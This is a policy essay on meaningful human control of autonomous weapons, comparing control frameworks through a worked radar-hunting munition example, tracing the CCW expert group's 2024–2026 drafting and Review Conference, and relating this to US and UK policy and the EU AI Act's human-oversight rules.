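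Autonomous weapons increase the number of people involved. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the engineers who develop AI form a diverse and scattered network whose members may change over time, which adds to the responsibility gap that AI's unpredictability already creates.

Verdiesen and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, that can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Accountability can fail in each layer of the grid. The machine may keep no retrievable information, which an army can fix by installing better data recorders. Even then, the operators may lack the skill to interpret the information, or they may be able to explain what happened but no institution makes them do so.

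Just Security urges states to specify which people exercise judgement, and where and when, instead of giving vague assurances. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain recommends "responsibility by design". The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* explains that this means building legal and ethical safeguards into a system from the start and maintaining them throughout its life. SIPRI (2025) includes feedback between users and developers in its map of good practices, and says it should continue after a system enters service. An operator who notices that a sensor confuses buses with troop carriers can then report the problem to the developers.

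*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* is more pessimistic. It treats the spread of decisions across people and machines as a basic operational, ethical and legal challenge rather than a straightforward problem to solve. Naming a responsible person on a form is not enough. It does not satisfy the tracing condition, because that person may not understand the system, and it would not have saved the families, because everyone on the form relied on the same old photographs.

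An officer might have saved them if given the duty to check new pictures shortly before the strike and the authority to call the pilot back. Commanders could give an officer the same duty for an off-the-loop weapon, but that officer's authority would end at launch.

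## One weapon judged by each framework

Writers in the four families use many of the same conditions, but they apply them to different people and at different moments.

| Condition | Operator (NATO's six dimensions) | Limits on the weapon and its use | Reasons (tracking and tracing) | Advance control across an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A separate dimension | The commander can choose another weapon | Authority must match responsibility | Planners choose the target and the weapon |
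| Power to intervene | A separate dimension, which includes limits set beforehand | In most lists, though Horowitz and Scharre do not require it | Needed where the machine alone would miss a reason | Wood does not require it after launch |
| Time | A separate dimension | Part of "timely" action and intervention | Enough for people to act on their responsibility | Often hours or days of planning |
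| Situation understanding | A separate dimension | Required of the commander | People and machine together must detect what matters | Spread across the staff |
| System understanding | A separate dimension | Required | At least one person must have it | Users need enough to set sensible limits |
| Predictability | A separate dimension | Required, and a main reason for the limits | At least one person must grasp the possible effects | Users must roughly foresee the effects |
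| Limits on use | One way to affect behaviour | Central | One way to improve tracking | Central |
| Accountability | Not a dimension | In most lists | Central to tracing | Central for Verdiesen and colleagues |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Absent | Absent | Central to tracking | Absent |

System understanding and predictability appear in every column in much the same form, since somebody has to know how the weapon works and roughly what it will do. Situation understanding also appears in every column, but who has it varies. For the NATO researchers it is usually the operator at the screen, for the lawyers the commander who approves the attack, and in Ekelhof's air strike a group of staff at headquarters.

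Only the philosophers make responsiveness to reasons a condition. The other writers also want a weapon to hold its fire when there is good reason to, but rely on people and limits to make that happen. Freedom of choice is nearly as distinctive, because only the NATO researchers include pressure from workload and a unit's culture. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, choice means only picking a suitable weapon or rejecting the autonomous one. Accountability is missing from the NATO list because Boardman and Butcher treat compliance with law and ethics as a purpose of control rather than a part of it.

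The book chapter *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, December 2025) reduces the conditions to three. People must be able to understand how the AI reaches its decisions and to intervene effectively, and someone must be accountable for the result. This list is easy to remember and suits software that advises a doctor or a judge. It suits weapons less well because it leaves out limits on use and the user's knowledge of where the weapon will act. Liu and Xu also sort tasks by risk and put autonomous weapons in the highest class, where AI may only support a person who makes the final decision. Any weapon that picks its own targets fails that rule, however small the area it searches.

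### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an army has a loitering munition that searches for enemy air defence radars. When it detects a radar signal, it checks the source with a camera and dives if the image matches its target profile. The officer who launches it sets the search area and can recall it at any time during the search. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

When the munition finds a target, a video link shows the officer the picture 12 seconds before the last moment she can stop the strike. She needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to judge what she sees and 1 to press the abort button. That adds up to 14 seconds, so the override comes two seconds too late.

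The search area covers 100 square km and contains, on average, two civilian objects that resemble an air defence radar, such as a weather radar on a trailer (0.02 per square km). The munition wrongly attacks 5 per cent of the look-alikes it encounters. It therefore makes an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 mistaken strikes per mission, or one every ten missions.

The officer then reduces the area to 25 square km, which contains 0.5 look-alikes on average. The expected number of misidentifications falls to 0.025 per mission, or one per forty missions.

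That improvement depends on how long the munition searches. If it still flies for an hour, it passes over each object four times as often as before. If every pass carried an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the expected number would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 0.093, and almost all the benefit would disappear. The real figure would probably lie between that and the figure for a single pass, because a camera that recognises a weather radar correctly once will often do so again. The officer can avoid the problem by cutting the search time to a quarter as well.

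A smaller area also makes the munition less likely to find its target, so the reduction helps most when the officer knows something about where the target is. If the enemy has one radar that could be anywhere in the 100 square km, the smaller area contains it only a quarter of the time, and the army would still make one mistaken strike for every ten radars it found. If intelligence reports give an 80 per cent chance that the radar is inside the smaller area, the rate falls to one mistaken strike for every 32 radars found.

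### The verdicts before and after

None of the frameworks comes with a numerical pass mark, so the verdicts below are judgements about how each would apply.

| Family | 100 square km | 25 square km |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Live control fails and prior control is weak | Live control still fails, but prior control is better |
| Limits | Fails | Passes on the more permissive lists and fails on the stricter ones |
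| Reasons | Tracking fails, though tracing may succeed | The same, unless something keeps civilians out of the area |
| Advance control | Under control, but perhaps used recklessly | Under control and used with more care |

For the NATO researchers, the main problem is time. A smaller area on the map does not lengthen the 12 seconds, so the officer cannot supervise individual strikes in either case. But Boardman and Butcher also count influence in advance as control, so she has some in both cases, and more in the smaller area, where her staff can study recent photographs more closely. This preparation might even make the override usable. If she already knows about the weather radar, she may need only 5 seconds to judge the picture instead of 8, which brings the total down to 11. With only one second to spare, though, she would sometimes be too late. Having the munition circle once more before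 it dives would be more dependable, but it would also give the enemy time to switch off the radar or shoot the munition down.

The reduction in area matters most for the family of frameworks concerned with limits. The larger area probably contains two look-alikes whose locations nobody has identified, so the officer lacks the "reasonable certainty" about effects that Boulanin and colleagues require. In 2016, Article 36 asked when a commander's knowledge of a widening area becomes too diluted to support a legal judgement, and found no answer in the law. In the smaller area, the staff can look for the look-alikes and enter them on a no-strike list that the munition checks before it attacks. The list protects a weather radar on a roof but not one on a trailer, which may have moved since the staff took the photograph.

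Horowitz and Scharre would probably accept the munition in the smaller area, because they do not insist on a means of recall if trained operators understand the weapon and its limits. The ICRC's 2021 proposal also requires a human who supervises and can intervene, but this officer can intervene only until the munition finds a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the munition in both areas, because the override comes too late to stop it from in effect picking its own target, and 25 square km is far too large an area for anyone to say that a person chose the target.

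Reducing the sensor's error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would produce a different disagreement. Over the full 100 square km, the expected number of misidentifications would fall to 0.01, less than half the figure for the smaller area with the old sensor. At a workshop that Boulanin and colleagues held in June 2019, some experts argued that more sophisticated weapons will need less control by their users. They could accept the new sensor in place of the smaller area. Others argued that the law requires people to make judgements in context, whatever the machine can do. For them, the larger area would remain a problem because the officer still would not know what is in it.

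The munition fails the philosophers' tracking condition because it would dive at a genuine radar even if a family had parked beside it, and the officer would recognise the danger too late. This could happen in both areas, though less often in the smaller one. The munition would meet the condition if the 25 square km were a fenced firing range with guards who kept families away. It may meet the tracing condition in either area, provided that one person knows about the error rate and the late override, and accepts responsibility for the consequences.

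For Wood, the officer controls the munition whether the area is 25 or 100 square km, because it carries out her decision to destroy any air defence radar within certain boundaries. Launching it over 100 square km may be reckless, but she would still be in control. In Ekelhof's approach, the size of the area matters only indirectly. If the analysts have time to check photographs of 25 square km before launch but not of 100, the organisation can make a proper decision only about the smaller area.

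### A school opens after launch

Now suppose the officer uses the smaller area and launches the munition at 9.00. At 9.10, teachers open a temporary school in an empty building next to a real enemy radar.

The school does not look like a radar, so the expected number of misidentifications is still 0.025. The calculation does not account for the new danger, because the munition would be hitting the right target. The number of children its warhead might kill has changed, and therefore so has the judgement about whether the expected harm is excessive.

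This change most affects the family of frameworks concerned with limits. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. The attack is therefore under way at 9.10, and the officer has a duty to cancel or suspend it if she learns about the school. They also hold that an attack's lawfulness depends on whether the assumptions behind it remain valid, and the no-strike list dates from before the school opened. So on their account, a munition that was acceptable at 9.00 needs a supervisor at 9.10. Horowitz and Scharre would still consider it under control, because the officer made an informed decision based on what she knew at launch.

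The verdict on the operator depends on when she learns about the school. If a patrol reports it at 9.20 and the munition finds the radar at 9.40, she has twenty minutes to recall the munition, whereas her override for the weather radar came two seconds too late. If nobody reports the school, she first sees it on the video link, with 12 seconds left. The time available to an operator therefore runs from the moment the information arrives, which may be long before the weapon finds a target. A project that measures only how quickly officers respond to the video would miss this, as well as what happens when the enemy jams the radio and the officer knows about the school but cannot recall the munition.

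The school's opening should not change the verdict on tracking. At 9.00, when no school existed, the condition already covered whether the system would respond to a new one. Somebody should have made that judgement earlier, and the opening tests it. If the patrol, the officer and the munition respond as they should, that is some evidence that the whole system tracks the presence of civilians better than the failed override suggested.

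Wood's verdict on control does not change either, but he might judge blame differently. If the local authorities had announced the opening a week earlier, the officer should have expected it and chosen a different area or time. If nobody could have known, she would still have been in control, but the deaths would be a tragedy rather than her fault. Verdiesen and colleagues focus on oversight, so they would mainly ask whether anyone had the job of passing on the patrol's report. If it sat in another unit's inbox until noon, the organisation had the knowledge and the power to prevent the strike but did not get the report to the people who could stop it.

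### What the disagreement is about

The people judging this munition could agree on every figure and still reach different verdicts, partly because they want control for different purposes. Suppose a crewed aircraft attacking the same radar would make 0.04 mistaken strikes per mission, compared with 0.025 for the munition in the smaller area. Someone who wants control to protect civilians then has a reason to prefer the munition, if the two are otherwise equal. Boulanin and colleagues contrast this concern for results with a concern for the process of deciding, which requires a person to think about each use of force. Taken strictly, the concern for process would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against purely military targets with nobody inside, such as incoming missiles. It would therefore matter whether the radar has a crew, although this does not affect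 the calculation of mistaken strikes.

Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar disagreement about the law between two schools of thought on meaningful human control. One school sees it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law, while the other sees it as an additional requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unacceptable. If the officer could show that her attack met all the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, members of the first school would have no further objection, but members of the second might.

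People also disagree about whether the controller is the officer at the screen, the commander who approved the area, or the whole staff. Horowitz and Scharre do not require any one person to have complete information, as long as each answers for their own decisions and does not trust the others blindly. Roff and Moyes want control at the level where somebody judges the individual attack, so they could accept the officer or her immediate commander as the controller, but not a general who had approved the use of such munitions across the whole front.

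The remaining disagreement is about when humans must exercise control. Wood holds that a sound decision at 9.00 can be enough, but Boulanin and colleagues want supervision wherever circumstances may change after launch. Evidence on how often patrols report such changes in time could narrow this disagreement.

An army could decide who controls the weapon, and when, without deciding why human control matters. It could require the launching officer to use photographs less than a day old, limit the search to fifteen minutes, keep a link to the patrols in the area, and recall the munition if a report of civilians arrives or the link fails. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could support that rule, as could someone who cares about responsibility, but a person who believes that no machine should select a target with people inside would still object.

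## Use in weapons policy

An army can adopt a rule like that for its own officers, but states have spent more than a decade trying to agree on an international one, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Delegates have kept some of the frameworks' conditions in the drafts and removed others, and a few were never included.

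### How the expert group works

The CCW has 128 member states. After three years of informal talks, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017. The group consists of national delegations of diplomats, military officers and lawyers. The ICRC, campaigners and academics can speak as observers but take no part in decisions.

The group works by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. This favours states that want a weaker text, because they can block the whole report until a clause is removed and lose little if the talks fail. States that want a stronger text can also block the report, but may end up with no text at all. The group cannot make law. It reports to the member states, which may decide, again by consensus, to negotiate a protocol that would bind only the states that accept it.

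In 2023 the member states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last four words let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" during the group's second session of 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026. The group met formally for ten days a year, and the chair held many informal consultations. Delegates agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was, so any clause could still be dropped on the last evening.

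### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the rolling text of November 2024 already referred to "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, and it prohibited weapons that operate without it. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes how delegates debated the phrase at an online meeting in May 2025. Austria and Belgium accepted the phrase but preferred to include "meaningful". Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the ICRC also supported it. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, so dropping "meaningful" had not won over the main objectors.

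Brazil, one of the new phrase's supporters, called it an elegant way to show that the human control required varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. Most of the frameworks share this idea that the threshold for control depends on the use.

The phrase can also be used to justify less control. Suppose an army's munitions lose their radio link whenever they fly between tall buildings. One officer might keep them out of cities because a city requires more control than the army can provide, while another might treat the missing link as part of the context and decide that less control is appropriate there. Human Rights Watch raised this danger at the meeting, arguing that the level of control should determine which contexts are acceptable, not the reverse.

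Delegates also disagreed about the difference between judgement and control. The UK defined judgement as the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting its effects. Australia counted design and testing as control measures. South Africa used "control" for direct operation of the weapon during targeting. Pakistan suggested in September 2025 that judgement means answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that control is the power to act on the answers. Under Pakistan's definition, the officer with the late override in the radar example has judgement without control, because she can recognise a wrong target on her screen but cannot stop the strike.

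### The chair's questions about timing and context

Before the May 2025 meeting, in den Bosch asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. He also asked whether people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand, and which features of the context should determine how much control they need and when.

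Varella reports that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. France wanted people to limit the mission in time, space and objectives, and added that the operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and that some situations call for more direct control. The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects, which does not require steering the weapon at every moment. Russia also listed limits on targets, duration and area as forms of control, but wanted each state to choose its own.

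These answers are closer to Wood's position than to that of Human Rights Watch, which insisted on control at the time of the attack. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the value of an off switch depends on how long the operator has to use it, and that the value of preset limits depends on how long ago someone set them. Austria also wanted control during both development and engagement, but noted that indirect control can be a different kind of control without coming earlier.

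Ireland gave the fullest answer on how context affects the control a weapon needs. It said that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town, and that a target that is hard to distinguish from civilians needs more human judgement. Ireland also wanted states to consider how predictable the weapon is and how reliably it can comply with the law. The Interagency Institute, another participant, warned that control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within the limits of human thinking, but no delegation proposed a limit in seconds.

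### The rolling text of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025 has five parts, called boxes. Box I describes the weapons, Box II restates existing law, Box III contains prohibitions and the requirement for human control, Box IV covers the weapon's life from development onwards, and Box V covers accountability. The table summarizes paragraphs 6 and 7 of Box III and lists the conditions they correspond to.

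| Clause | Content | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | People need context-appropriate judgement and control so that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law | Lawful use as the purpose of control |
| 7A | A responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Accountability and human judgement |
| 7B | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Predictability and limits on use |
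| 7C | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, even by learning during use | Limits that stay in force after launch |
| 7D | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself | Power to intervene |
| 7E | A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Limits on area and targets |

Frameworks based on limits are the best represented, with limits appearing in clauses 7B, 7C and 7E. Some of the NATO researchers' dimensions appear in other boxes. Under Box IV, states should use testing and training to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities. Under Box V, they should provide understandable interfaces, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed as a contribution to users' "functional understanding". Situation understanding is only implied, since people must know what is there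 to assess whether a strike is legal.

The text addresses time to decide only by requiring that deactivation be "timely", and no clause gives an operator a minimum period to think. It addresses freedom of choice only through a provision in Box IV on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Box V makes people responsible for their decisions about these weapons, but unlike tracing, it does not require that one person both understand the weapon and accept the blame. The text has no equivalent to the philosophers' demand that a weapon respond to human reasons.

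The officer's radar-hunting munition could probably meet clauses 7B to 7E if she limited its search to 25 square km and a short time. Her override comes two seconds too late, but this would not breach any of the clauses because she can recall the munition earlier in its flight. The "and/or" in 7D means that even a munition nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its search.

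Paragraph 7 is also only a recommendation, since it uses "should". The November 2024 version's ban on weapons without context-appropriate control had disappeared. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch had moved the requirement for control out of Box II because that box covers existing law. The requirement remained, but the move made it easier to argue that the requirement was new.

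### Four words removed twice

In January 2026 Human Rights Watch welcomed much of the December text but objected to the deletion of a call for states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. It wanted the words restored because it considered them essential to making control meaningful. It also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control.

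Clause 7B still covered predictability, since people had to be able to anticipate the effects. The other three words, "traceable", "explainable" and "reliable", add separate requirements. If the munition that mistook a combine harvester for an armoured vehicle is traceable, an investigator can reconstruct what its sensors recorded. If it is explainable, the commander can learn why a harvester matched the target profile, perhaps before the next launch. If it is reliable, it performs as well in the valley as it did in tests. Predictability does not ensure reliability, because a commander might correctly anticipate that a weapon will sometimes hit harvesters, and farmers would be in just as much danger.

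The words soon returned in the chair's June 2026 text and, according to the ICRC, were also in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft report. But they met new opposition at the group's last session, which began on 31 August. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, reports that Russia, India and Israel called terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already use these terms, and offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

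Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for weapons that people can predict. The chair tried to keep the paragraph by adding explanations of its four terms, but none of those terms appears in the final report.

### The last session

Before the session, the ICRC had called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty, though it wanted to add two of its 2021 proposals. The first was a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it feared that police forces and armed groups would also acquire them. The second would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC traced this limit to clause 7E of the December text,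 but it had since been removed.

On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. She asked them to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. He had cut a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the draft. Switzerland called it the minimum, and Brazil considered any further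 dilution untenable. The chair sent the paragraphs on the role of humans to an informal meeting that evening.

What followed took place largely in private. The Washington Post, whose report NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises, relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over about 15 hours behind closed doors, it reported, American and Russian diplomats removed:

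- the requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a clause obliging users to consider ethics
- a provision that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike

Each delegation had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

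Reuters had already reported that most countries supported the draft while the United States and Russia were proposing late changes. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) adds that Washington had formally approached at least six governments about its position. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington wanted a consensus. The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September.

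### What the adopted text kept and lost

The comparison below is with the December draft. It draws mainly on the accounts in 한겨레21 and the Washington Post and on what delegates said at the time.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition deleted |
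| Number of engagements | One of four listed limits | Deleted |
| "Military objects" only | Included | Gone by the July draft |
| Ethics | Due regard | Deleted |
| Changes to mission parameters | Human intervention required if significant | Deleted or weakened |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Review of modified weapons | States "should" ensure it | Deleted |
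| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" conduct it | States "must", within their existing obligations |

The entry on mission parameters is uncertain. 한겨레21 lists the requirement for human approval among the deletions, but a United Nations transcript shows that a few hours before adoption Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. A weaker version may therefore have survived.

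The December draft had no separate clause requiring humans to verify targets identified by AI. The closest was 7A, which required a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A later draft must therefore have included more specific wording, which the United States and Russia then had removed.

The new word order, "control and human judgment", makes only the judgement clearly human. Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep "human judgement and control", and supporters of that wording worried that "control" alone could include control by a machine. Under that reading, a commander might judge an operation lawful and leave software to control the individual strikes. Türkiye stated for the record that the adopted phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant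 direct human control.

Losing the limit on the number of engagements could matter more in battle. If a munition has to stop after one strike, somebody has a chance to look again before the next, whereas a munition with only a time limit could strike four times in its permitted fifteen minutes.

Some conditions did survive. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise it. He also listed measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, the latter based on people being able to understand its use and anticipated effects. System understanding and accountability therefore survived better than predictability. Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations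 and had lost important paragraphs at the last minute, but was still a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) contains a similar verdict.

The group also changed its description of the weapons. The December text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the adopted text, the parts need only be "operating together", and the test is what the combination can do. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover much more. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and the nearest launcher fires, the parts that make up the weapon can change from one strike to the next. Anyone applying a framework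 for human control would first have to decide which machines and operators to examine.

The chair also stated for the record that a weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves chosen the specific group of targets it strikes, such as a particular formation. The weapon falls inside the description if they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which objects to hit. An officer who sends a munition after "any air defence radar" in an area is therefore using an autonomous weapon. She may not be using one if she sends it after a particular battery that her staff found in recent photographs, even though the munition flies the same route and makes the final approach by itself.

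### The case that existing law is enough

The United States and Russia argue that the law of armed conflict already fully governs autonomous weapons and that new rules are unnecessary. In May 2025 the American delegation pointed out that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such. It accepted that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with the law, but said there are others. It also thought an umbrella term would cause confusion because every state would interpret it differently, and wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them.

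Russia called the term subjective and foreign to international law. In September 2026 it told delegates that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. India and Türkiye also support the American position, according to Le Poidevin.

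The argument that human control is not a separate legal requirement is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. Australia and the UK, which both supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", agreed with it. They see human control as a means of obeying the law, and the UK considers it an essential one. But this does not show that new rules are unnecessary. Austria replied that states have often made new law for new weapons, as they did for cluster munitions, and warned in 2026 that without common rules each country would interpret the existing ones in its own way. If Russia's approach prevailed, one army could recheck an area every ten minutes and another once a day, and both could claim to have human control.

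The dispute over the deleted prohibition was partly about how to interpret existing law. The December draft banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". According to 한겨레21, the United States objected that this duplicated another paragraph, which allows states to use the weapons only in accordance with international law. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on available information, and does not require users to foresee the weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. Austria considered the clause a plain statement of existing law that nobody had challenged before.

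The United States and Israel both wanted the clause changed or removed, but they disagreed about what existing law requires. On the American delegation's view, deleting the clause changed nothing, while on Israel's, the clause would have added a duty. This disagreement supports Austria's case for putting the law's requirements in writing.

The September deletions also fit poorly with the American delegation's 2025 request for detailed measures instead of an umbrella term. According to the Washington Post, the delegation later helped remove several of the most detailed measures, while an umbrella term stayed in.

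### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states received the report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A year earlier, 42 states had jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by September 2026 Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

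Under the consensus rule, a majority of that size was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law applies. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group finishes drafting it.

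The new mandate goes further than the last one because it requires the group to draft an instrument, not just elements of one. But delegates will negotiate each clause without knowing whether it will be binding, which gives governments reason to resist wording they might accept in a voluntary framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had jointly described the conference as the clearest path to such negotiations. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

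### British and American policy

While the talks continue, national policies set many of the practical rules. The British government's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", but British delegates went further in May 2025, saying that people must be able to make informed judgements about using such weapons and to control their effects.

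The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgement does not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by making a sound decision to launch, much as Wood proposes.

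The directive is more specific about design and approval:

- Testers must show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. Otherwise it must stop or ask the operator for input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
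- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some supervised defences against fast attacks on ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need.

These requirements cover predictability, limits on use, system understanding and some power to intervene. Like the UN drafts, they do not guarantee the operator a minimum time to decide or protect an officer who overrules the machine. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles to AI in weapons. Under those principles, AI should be "traceable" and "reliable", two of the four words dropped in Geneva.

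The American government thus requires for its own weapons much of what it resisted including in international texts. One explanation is that other governments could hold the United States to an agreed text, whereas the Pentagon can waive parts of its own directive or rewrite it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a revision. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. The definitions determine which weapons need senior review, so a narrower definition of "autonomous" could exempt a weapon from that review without changing the weapon or the rules on human judgement.

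## Use in rules for civilian and frontier AI

Outside the military, lawmakers usually write about "human oversight" rather than human control, but they require many of the same things. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or identifies faces in a crowd, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the Act's terms, the provider is the company that develops a system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

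### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The stated aims do not include fair responsibility, which drives much of the debate about weapons.

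A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Both kinds must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the threshold varies with the use, as it does for weapons. The table matches the specific requirements to the NATO researchers' dimensions.

| Paragraph | What people must be able to do | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
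| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance | System understanding, and some ability to predict behaviour |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Freedom of choice |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | System understanding |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Freedom of choice and ability to affect behaviour |
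| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Ability to affect behaviour |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, have two people confirm each match before anyone acts on it | None; it adds a second human judgement |

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 job applications a day. Software scores each one from 0 to 100, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. Under 4(a), she might need to know that the software has processed few applicants older than 60 and scores them unreliably. She must also be able to notice anomalies, such as a run of low scores for applicants from one town, so she needs some idea of what normal scores look like.

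Clause 4(b) is weaker than it appears. A half-hour course could teach the recruiter that people tend to follow the software, but she might still follow it herself. The clause belongs with freedom of choice because someone who always accepts the score is not really choosing.

Under 4(c), she has to be able to tell what a score of 62 means. It could mean that the applicant has a 62 per cent chance of passing probation, or that the applicant did better than 62 per cent of the other applicants.

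Clause 4(d) gives her the broadest power, since it applies "in any particular situation". It also lets her reverse an output, which matters if the software has already emailed a rejection. But the clause would not help much if her manager kept asking why she had overruled the software thirty times that month, so Boardman and Butcher's point about a unit's culture applies to offices too.

The stop function in 4(e) has to leave the system in a safe state. Here that could mean holding applications until a person reads them. If the software rejected every unscored applicant when someone pressed stop, it would halt without reaching a safe state.

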